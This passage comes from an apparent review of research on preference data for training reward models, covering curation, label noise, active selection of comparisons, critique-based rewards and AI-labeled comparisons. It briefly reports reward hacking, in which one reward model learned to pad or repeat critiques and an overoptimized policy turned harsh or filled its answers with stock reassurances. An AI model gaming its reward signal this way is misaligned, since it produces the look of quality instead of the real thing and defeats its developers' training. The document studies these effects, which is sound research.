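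This effect is much larger than the one in Malik and colleagues' experiment, and the comparison changed only the preference data. But this experiment also used nearly 200 times as many extra pairs and a much larger reward model. The in-house tests follow the method of Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, and the result comes from one run with each reward model.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Most public preference data is more mixed than StackExchange votes, which come from one source with fairly consistent standards. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. The team then used a small number of human labels to decide which existing labels to trust.

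The first stage began with 80,000 pairs and grew to about a million over eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on human-labeled ones.
2. For each human-labeled pair, they searched the unverified pool for similar pairs. They retrieved eight if the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident it was in a correct ranking.
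3. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs and pooled their votes. Their prompts included similar pairs that people had already labeled, as examples.
4. Human annotators verified further pairs, which joined the test set and the supply of examples.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the model trained on human-verified pairs and with either the other model or the AI judges. About 26 million pairs passed.

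People then checked a sample of these decisions. They agreed with the labels on 86% of the pairs that the two reward models kept, and thought 92% of the labels marked for reversal were wrong. With two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%.

The human annotation effort was small. Fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 each.

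The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6. The choice of base model still mattered, since a reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged only 79.3.

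### What the human labels contributed

To separate the effect of data quantity from that of quality, Liu and colleagues repeated the process with an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the seed data. With curated pairs, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage. The next table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage.

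| Data used | No filtering | Filtering by AI alone | Filtering guided by people | The same, plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After 4 rounds | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After 8 rounds | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing rejected labels added 4 points after eight rounds when people had guided the filtering, but only 0.3 without human guidance. A label known to be wrong is useful, but the AI judges and reward model could not identify wrong labels reliably enough by themselves.

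The first-round results are similar. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which is probably noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled pairs raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved without examples.

The working conditions of the annotators mattered as well. In another test, the same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs:

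| What annotators had | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labeling may not be real. The gain from the full protocol is much too large to explain that way. But language models wrote the guidelines, and annotators could ask an AI assistant to run code or check a fact, as long as they made the final decision. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for equipping annotators well than for human judgment as such. On pairs with an objective answer, unaided people matched the verified labels 81% of the time and AI judges 75%, while AI judges guided by human examples reached 93%.

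Two differences may explain why 15 million forum votes improved reward models while 12 million uncurated pairs did not. First, Liu and colleagues' pool combined sources that had labeled pairs by different standards. When they pooled almost all the popular public datasets, the reward model averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences also led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Second, Liu and colleagues used reward models of at most 8 billion parameters, while forum votes brought consistent gains on objective tests only at 72 billion. Nobody has tested whether a much larger reward model could learn more from the uncurated pool.

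### Policies trained with the Skywork models

Most of this evidence is benchmark scores, but Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with four reward models, two old and two new. The policy scores are averages over four tests of responses to user requests.

| Reward model | Benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
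| Older Skywork, Llama, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, ranking the reward models by benchmark score gives the same order as ranking them by the scores of the policies trained with them. The most informative comparison is between the two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which come from the same Llama family. Replacing the old one with the new one raised the policies' scores by 9.3 and 6.4 points. Both policies also narrowly beat the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

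Some of this advantage may come from the prompts, which Liu and colleagues selected from their own pool of preference data. The new reward models had probably been trained on many of them, and in Malik and colleagues' experiment, policies did worse when their reward models had been trained on other prompts. The comparison also changes both the quantity and quality of the data. The ablations that separate the two evaluate only reward models, so they don't measure how much a policy gains from human filtering.

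### Errors and disagreements

Cleaning a dataset requires some idea of which labels are wrong, and the estimated share of wrong labels varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 3.6% in HelpSteer, a fairly small human-labeled dataset, and 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

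The second figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of Meta's reward models. If 39% of labels contradicted people's real preferences, a reward model that had learned those preferences perfectly would agree with only 61% of the labels. Yet Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, and its safety reward model agreed with 75% of the harmlessness labels. Either the estimate counts many close calls as errors, or the labels are biased rather than noisy, differing from real preferences in a consistent way that a reward model can learn.

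In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model often scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. These conflicts are similarly ambiguous, because either the label or the reward model could be wrong.

It helps to separate labeling errors from disagreements between annotators, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does. If an annotator calls one response better but gives it the lower grade, the label contradicts itself and should be removed. If two annotators judge the same pair differently because they value different things, neither has made a mistake. It is less clear whether to keep these disputed pairs, and two experiments point in opposite directions.

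In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data that several people had labeled. They formed four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate mixture, and a random sample. The mixture produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement pairs produced by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, and the table gives the rank correlations.

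| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement pairs were best for learning factual consistency, perhaps because labelers easily agree on plain factual errors. The mixture was better for coherence and relevance, which take more judgment. It also produced the policy with the highest ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. But ROUGE is a poor measure, because Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched labelers' preferences only about half the time on summaries from policies trained with human feedback.

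Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommended nearly the opposite in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and trained a second reward model only on the pairs with the largest gaps.

Lin and colleagues argue that a single label overstates certainty. If a share p of people prefer response A and the dataset records only "A", the recorded loss differs from the loss averaged over many annotators by (1 − p) times the gap between the two responses' scores. They conclude that the average squared difference is smallest when p is high and varies little between pairs. But their formula treats p and the score gap as independent, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model one determines the other. The two losses are equal when the scores are equal, so the proof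 doesn't show that near-ties do the most harm.

The experiments are more convincing. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the human label on 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half of those in the fifth with the smallest gaps. Lin and colleagues then trained three policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows the win rates in percent.

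| Policy | Before RLHF | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Discarding about half of the comparisons improved all three policies by 5 to 11 points. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset after seeing the results, which makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, but they did the same for the random subsets.

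It is less clear why the filter worked. The second reward models were no more accurate than those trained on random subsets of the same size, but they assigned higher probabilities to the chosen responses, perhaps only because their scores were farther apart. Wider gaps between scores have the same effect as a lower β, so part of the improvement may come from stronger optimization rather than from rewards that better match human preferences.

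### Why the two experiments pull apart

Gooding and Mansoor got their worst results when they trained only on disputed pairs. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead of the largest, accuracy fell below 50%. Their win rates also generally declined when they filtered so strictly that less than about half of the data remained, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

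Label quality probably explains why the results conflict in the middle of the range. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labelers, and the disputed pairs in Gooding and Mansoor's sets had several votes each. Close pairs in such data can train the reward model to detect subtle differences in quality. HH-RLHF typically has one label per pair, and on the closest pairs that label matched GPT-4's judgment no better than chance, so removing those pairs loses little information.

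Gooding and Mansoor filtered pairs by disagreement between people, while Lin and colleagues filtered them by a reward model's uncertainty. A reward model can give two responses similar scores because people are divided over them, or because it hasn't yet learned a difference that is obvious to people. Discarding the second kind of pair removes examples that could teach the model that difference. In their first stage, Liu and colleagues instead sought out pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, but they also relabeled them carefully.

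A developer with several votes per pair can keep disputed pairs by labeling them with the share of annotators who preferred each response. In one of Gooding and Mansoor's examples, 11 annotators chose each of the two summaries. An ordinary label would train the reward model to score an arbitrary one higher, but a 50% label trains it to score them equally. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from repeated annotations. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses annotators' ratings of how much better one response is, and finds that reward models then make less confident predictions on close pairs.

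Meta used its strength ratings to require a larger score gap between two responses when the preference was strong. This raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%, so the benefit of strength ratings may be modest.

### More labels or better ones

More labels help most when they contain information the reward model lacks. This was true of the first tens of thousands of comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and of Meta's fresh batches from each new policy. It was also true of forum votes on questions with right answers, if the reward model was large enough to learn from them. Even then, returns diminish quickly, as in the square-root-of-log law that Aouad and colleagues derived for a simulated annotator.

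Better labels matter more when the existing ones conflict, or when the difference between two responses takes effort to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. When annotators pay little attention, the information in each label grows with the square of the attention paid. If attention is proportional to time, an annotator who spends twice as long on half as many pairs provides twice as much information in total. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that guidelines and tools made the same annotators' labels far more useful. The square relationship stops applying once annotators are paying close attention, and a second annotator or a new prompt may then help more than extra time.

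There is little evidence on whether adding or cleaning preference labels improves policies more. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed that adding a very large amount of preference data can improve a policy, and Lin and colleagues showed that discarding half of a noisy dataset can too. None of these experiments compared the policies that result from spending the same labeling budget on each approach.

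## Experiments that choose which comparisons to collect or ask for reasons

Developers can learn more from the same labeling budget if each judgment provides more information. They can show annotators the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain, or ask annotators to write down why they chose a response.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Choosing which comparisons to collect goes back to 2017. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the RLHF method of that year trained several reward predictors and asked people about the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most, using disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. Most RLHF systems since then have paired responses at random.

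Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied the idea to large language models. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Gemini Nano, a small language model, writes 100 responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. An ensemble of ten small reward networks scores the responses. The networks start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point, so they tend to agree only where the comparisons so far have taught them the same thing.
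3. A selection rule uses the ten sets of scores to pick two responses per prompt.
4. The annotator chooses between the two, and the networks train on the new labels before the next batch.

One selection rule, infomax, uses an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. Suppose every network gives A a 50% chance of beating B. Their agreement suggests that people are split, so another label would add little information. If half of the networks give C a 10% chance of beating D and the other half give it 90%, the average is also 50%, but a label would help show which half is right. A single reward model would predict 50% for both pairs, so its predictions couldn't be used to distinguish them.

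Infomax can waste labels on responses that the ensemble already predicts are poor. Double Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one network at random from the ensemble and taking the response it scores highest, then doing the same with another network. If the two responses are the same, it draws again. Labels therefore go mostly to responses that might be the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated the annotator with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. To measure progress, they had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 responses and compared its choice with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind.

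The random-sampling baseline was at a disadvantage, however, because the networks trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000, so it could keep them all, while the random sampler had dropped most of its 30,000 by the end. Its networks retained some of what they had learned from the older labels, but a baseline that kept training on all 30,000 might have done better.

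### Scaling up

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same Google DeepMind group, led by Benjamin Van Roy. The group trained a policy as well as a reward model, both based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and an ensemble of 100 networks is used to pick the pair for labeling, which is the one where the networks' predictions vary most. Both the reward model and the policy update after every 64 labels.

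For one prompt, the algorithm had to classify the sentiment of a remark about getting water from food. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", which requires the annotator to choose between two different sentiments.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF here means the standard pipeline, which collects all comparisons from the starting policy. The annotator was again simulated, this time with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final policies.

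Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The new algorithm also learns from fresh on-policy responses and adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which keeps the policy from collapsing late in training. A version that had both features but chose pairs at random also beat offline RLHF by a wide margin. The benefit of selection is the gap between that version and the full algorithm, which must be smaller than tenfold.

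Asghari and colleagues also project that the new algorithm would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold saving. The saving would grow that much only if offline RLHF needed about 4.5 times as much data each time the new algorithm's data doubled. The projection is very speculative, because a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as offline RLHF had in the experiment.

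### Pairs with a large gap

A pair can be useful for training even if its label is easy to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open models and compared several rules for choosing pairs, including random choice, infomax and double Thompson sampling. It also introduced two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. One draws two sets of plausible scores from the ensemble, then takes the best response under the first and the worst under the second. The other picks the pair whose quality gap could be largest, given the uncertainty in the scores.

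These two rules gave the best results overall, both for reward models and for policies trained directly on the pairs. They matched or beat datasets built with fixed selection rules while using as little as a sixth of the labels. A large language model did the labeling. The result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that pairs with large score gaps made better training data, although they filtered existing human labels rather than choosing which comparisons to collect.

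### When random pairs work as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which comparisons to label. The researchers trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for labeling. Their selection method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Reward models and several versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

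Selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random, and it made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on labels from a safety reward model. Training on random pairs lowered the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while accuracy stayed level with selected pairs.

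Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are so informative that random pairs are enough. But their method has no ensemble, so it can't distinguish a pair people disagree on from one the model hasn't learned to judge. It also has no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues couldn't get competitive results without one. The experiment is good evidence against this method but weaker evidence against ensembles.

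Ensembles can miss errors that all their members share. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' design, all ten networks take as input the same frozen internal state of one language model. If that state leaves out something that matters to people, the networks can all make the same mistake, and a rule that selects comparisons by disagreement won't pick the ones that would reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors when they used ensembles to counter reward hacking. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares how a reward model's architecture and training affect the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

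*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptively selecting comparisons clearly beats random sampling when annotation is scarce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports gains from selecting comparisons with a simple uncertainty rule on existing preference datasets.

But people didn't label the selected pairs in any of the four larger experiments. Skywork-Reward-V2 comes closer, since it started from human labels and retrieved pairs like those its reward model got wrong, but language models labeled the retrieved pairs. Unlike simulated annotators, people may judge subtle pairs less carefully than obvious ones. If they fall back on length or tone when a choice is hard, selection could concentrate the budget on their least reliable judgments.

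### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, however well the developer chooses the pair. It doesn't show whether the annotator chose a response for its accuracy or its tone. This is a particular problem for generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning that rewards each correct verdict, which a model can reach by guessing.

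Lucky guesses might account for about a quarter of the correct verdicts of a reward model that is 80% accurate. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so if the 20% of verdicts that are wrong are all bad guesses, about another 20% should be correct by luck. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem for mathematics questions with open-ended answers, because a guess is almost never right.

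In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices. They counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't match the annotators' arguments well enough. The table compares their measurements with the guessing estimate.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques, estimated | The same, measured |
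|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65% | 54% | 44% |

The estimate is crude but roughly the right size. The measured figures may be somewhat too high, since a sound critique can make different points from the annotator's.

When a reward model is trained only on verdicts, a correct verdict earns full reward even if the critique is flawed. Lai and colleagues found with R-Align that these flaws can carry over to the policy.

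### Turning critiques into rewards

Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, compares the reward model's critique with a human one. The reward model judges each pair eight times. For each judgment, GPT-5 mini lists the main arguments in both critiques and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the reward model makes most of the human's points and few others. The reward is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
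- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is correct
- 1 + λ if the verdict is correct and the F1 score is above 0.5, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right about whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it compared them with human critiques, and 49% of the time when it judged them directly.

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward from the pair and the generated critique. MetaRM has to keep training alongside the reward model, because its predictions get worse as the reward model's critiques change.

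The method can itself lead to reward hacking. When an early version rewarded only the share of human arguments that the critique covered, the reward model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. In long runs that rewarded F1, it learned to repeat the same critique. This continued until the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extract more detail from each critique. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. One helper model reads a pair and writes up to five key points that a good critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the score is

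q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward is then 1 + 0.5 × q, or about 1.29, if the verdict is correct, and zero if it is wrong.

The key points also help when all eight judgments of a pair reach the wrong verdict. The reward model would normally learn nothing from that pair, because all eight judgments get the same reward. EnGRICH shows the model the marked key points, but not the right answer, and has it rewrite one of the failed judgments. If the new verdict is correct, the rewrite replaces the failed judgment in training.

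The first helper learns to write key points from the human critiques, then continues training on all 60,000 pairs. On pairs without a critique, it earns more reward if judgments with the correct verdict score higher under its key points. The finished reward model works without either helper.

### What the policies gained

RM-NLHF had a modest effect on reward model accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the published scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4, against 61.6 without the critique reward. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, which doesn't match its own scores.)

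The effect on the policy looks larger. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, one with RM-NLHF and one with a reward model trained only on verdicts. Averaged over four AI judges, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of direct comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so a bias toward longer answers in the judges can't explain the result. The margin ranged from 5 to 23 points across judges.

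Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and reward models based on Gemma3-12B. In the table, IFEval scores come from a program that checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, while scores on the other two tests come from AI judges.

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, initial policy | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
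| Trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH improved the policy by 2 to 3 points over training on verdicts only. The IFEval gain is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on an AI judge. RM-NLHF made almost no difference here, unlike in its own paper. Li and colleagues gave it a third as many human critiques, which may partly explain the result. Each method did best in the experiment its own developers ran, so an independent comparison would be useful.

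Some of EnGRICH's advantage may come from a stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into reference key points and labeled the second helper's training examples. The reward model improved steadily as Li and colleagues raised the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 labels. But Qwen3.7-Max's contribution grew along with the critiques, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the critiques from that of the stronger model.

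### Costs

Writing a critique takes longer than clicking on the better response. Both teams describe good critiques as expensive to collect, but both used existing ones from HelpSteer3 and neither measured the cost. Their baselines had the same number of pairs, although the same money might have bought many more labels without critiques, so we don't yet know whether critiques are worth their price. RM-NLHF adds a moderate amount of computing time, lengthening each training step by 26% for the smaller reward model and 17% for the larger one.

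Uncertainty-based selection adds little annotator time per label, but it requires many rounds. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, each of which must finish before the algorithm can choose the next pairs. People may need hours to give answers that a simulated annotator gives at once. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 are probably closer to what a human workforce can manage. Larger batches would lose some of the benefit, because the algorithm would choose many pairs before learning from any of them. Asghari and colleagues also tested retraining from scratch after every 25,600 labels. Shorter intervals improve the policy but require complete training runs more often, which soon becomes impractical.

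Selection also ties the dataset to the reward model used to choose the pairs. Asghari and colleagues point out that a pair that is informative now may stop being so once the reward model has learned from other labels. A new reward model with different weaknesses would need different pairs, and the old dataset would include them only by chance. More encouragingly, the pairs Melikidze and colleagues selected worked with several training algorithms. Written critiques should be easier to reuse because they describe the responses and don't depend on what a particular reward model had yet to learn. The HelpSteer3 critiques have helped train reward models from several model families.

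## Experiments with comparisons labeled by AI

A developer who can't afford more human labels can have a language model compare the responses. This replaces only the human annotators, and reward model training and reinforcement learning continue as before. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### How a model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical labeling procedure. The prompt starts with instructions, which may be one sentence or a page of criteria like those given to human annotators. For summaries, the criteria were coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The prompt then gives the original text and the two summaries, and ends with the words "Preferred Summary=". The model should continue with 1 or 2, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each.

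Language models often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore queried the labeling model twice per pair, swapping the responses the second time, and averaged the results. If the model gives response A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 70% for A. But if the model gives 90% to whichever response comes first, the label is 50%, which only trains the reward model to score both responses equally. Averaging removes the bias but doesn't show which response the model would have preferred without it. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%.

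The reward model can train on the probability itself. If p is the label for A, the loss is

loss = −p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is lowest when the score gap is log(p / (1 − p)). A 70% label therefore asks for a gap of 0.85, and a 99% label for a gap of 4.6.

The AI labels matched human labels more often when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Together with detailed criteria, this raised agreement on summaries from 76% to 78%. Eight worked examples in the prompt lowered it to 70%. The size of the labeler mattered more, since the smallest PaLM 2 reached only 63%. Humans agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in this dataset. This comparison makes the AI labeler look slightly better than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident.

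In 2023 they put the cost at 6 cents per pair, including both orders, against 67 cents for a human label.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, where they trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". For each pair of responses, they drew a principle at random and had a language model apply it in a multiple-choice question. They labeled about 183,000 pairs for harmlessness this way, added 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both.

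Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the annotators behind the older human labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer answers that explain their objections. Because these standards differed, the result is weak evidence that AI labels are more accurate. It does show a practical advantage of AI labels, since a developer can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting human labels again.

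A model that reasons before it labels a comparison usually states its choice in the reasoning, so its probabilities end up near 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better behavior by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest reward gap a label can imply to 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Training for too long also led to overoptimization. The policy became overly harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

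### A direct test against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels a year later. They took existing human comparisons for three tasks, relabeled the pairs with the largest PaLM 2, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained small PaLM 2 policies with each reward model and had people evaluate the responses. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the policy columns show how often people preferred the policy to the supervised model it started from. For harmless dialogue, the columns show the share of responses that people considered harmless, which was 64% for the supervised model.

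| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the policy trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Corrected for length, the figures were 47% and 50%.

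The AI-labeled reward models were 2 to 8 points less accurate than the human-labeled ones, yet the policies trained with them were as good or better. This may be partly because the accuracy test used human labels from the same datasets. A reward model trained on human labels could learn the habits of those annotators, which would raise its accuracy without making the policy better for anyone else.

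In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues labeled the summaries with a basic prompt and again with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt's labels matched people's judgments slightly more often (78% against 76%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74% against 78%). People still preferred the policy trained with that reward model 59% of the time. This compares only one pair of policies, but it is a further reason not to choose between sets of labels by reward model accuracy alone.

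In the main experiment, the labeler was much larger than the policy. When the labeler was the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time, although the reward model's accuracy was only 66%. The preference rate rose to 74% when Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the small labeler grade each response from 1 to 10 during training. Training a reward model on AI labels evidently loses some information, perhaps because the reward model's training pairs come from the starting policy and become outdated. Direct grading avoids this but takes more compute during training.

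### UltraFeedback

AI labeling spread among open-model developers with *UltraFeedback*, the dataset behind many of the experiments described so far. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by collecting about 64,000 prompts and having four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 graded all four answers in a single prompt, scoring them from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Averaging each answer's four grades and comparing the averages gives about 340,000 preference pairs.

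Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three sets of human preferences, then tested both on human comparisons.

| Test data | UltraFeedback only | With human preferences added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford, Reddit votes | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI, answers from web research | 65.1% | 65.2% |

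Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the first three tests, which came from the same sources as the added human data, but hardly changed on the fourth, which had no counterpart in the training data. The reward model apparently learned about the particular tasks and annotators in the first three tests from the human labels, but little about human preferences in general.

Ivison and colleagues also got a better policy from UltraFeedback than from human votes in Chatbot Arena. But the two datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better annotator than the voters.

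### Training the judge on its own reasoning

An off-the-shelf judge may apply different standards from the ones behind a dataset's labels. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, untrained judges trailed trained reward models by a relative 9 to 36% on test pairs from the dataset that the reward models had trained on. The absolute gap was about 6 points on UltraFeedback and 25 on UltraInteract, a set of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic.

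GPT-4 labeled the UltraFeedback comparisons, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about human preferences. It shows that an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters can't fully predict a stronger model's judgments.

Mahan and colleagues narrowed both gaps by training the judge on its own reasoning. They had the judge write out its reasoning and a verdict for each training pair, then used DPO to make attempts whose verdict matched the label more likely and the others less likely. Accuracy on UltraInteract rose from 69% to 90%, close to the reward models' 94%, and the gap on UltraFeedback disappeared. Training only on the attempts that matched the label left accuracy on UltraFeedback unchanged.

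Training a judge on reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model, lowered its score on UltraFeedback to 63%. Later rounds of training on the judge's own reasoning raised the score to 72%.

The trained judge was also more accurate on unfamiliar pairs. After training on UltraInteract, an ordinary scalar reward model scored below chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the trained judge reached 87%, up from 77% before training. Mahan and colleagues trained no policies, so it is unclear how much this gain would improve a policy trained with the judge.

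### Combining human and AI labels

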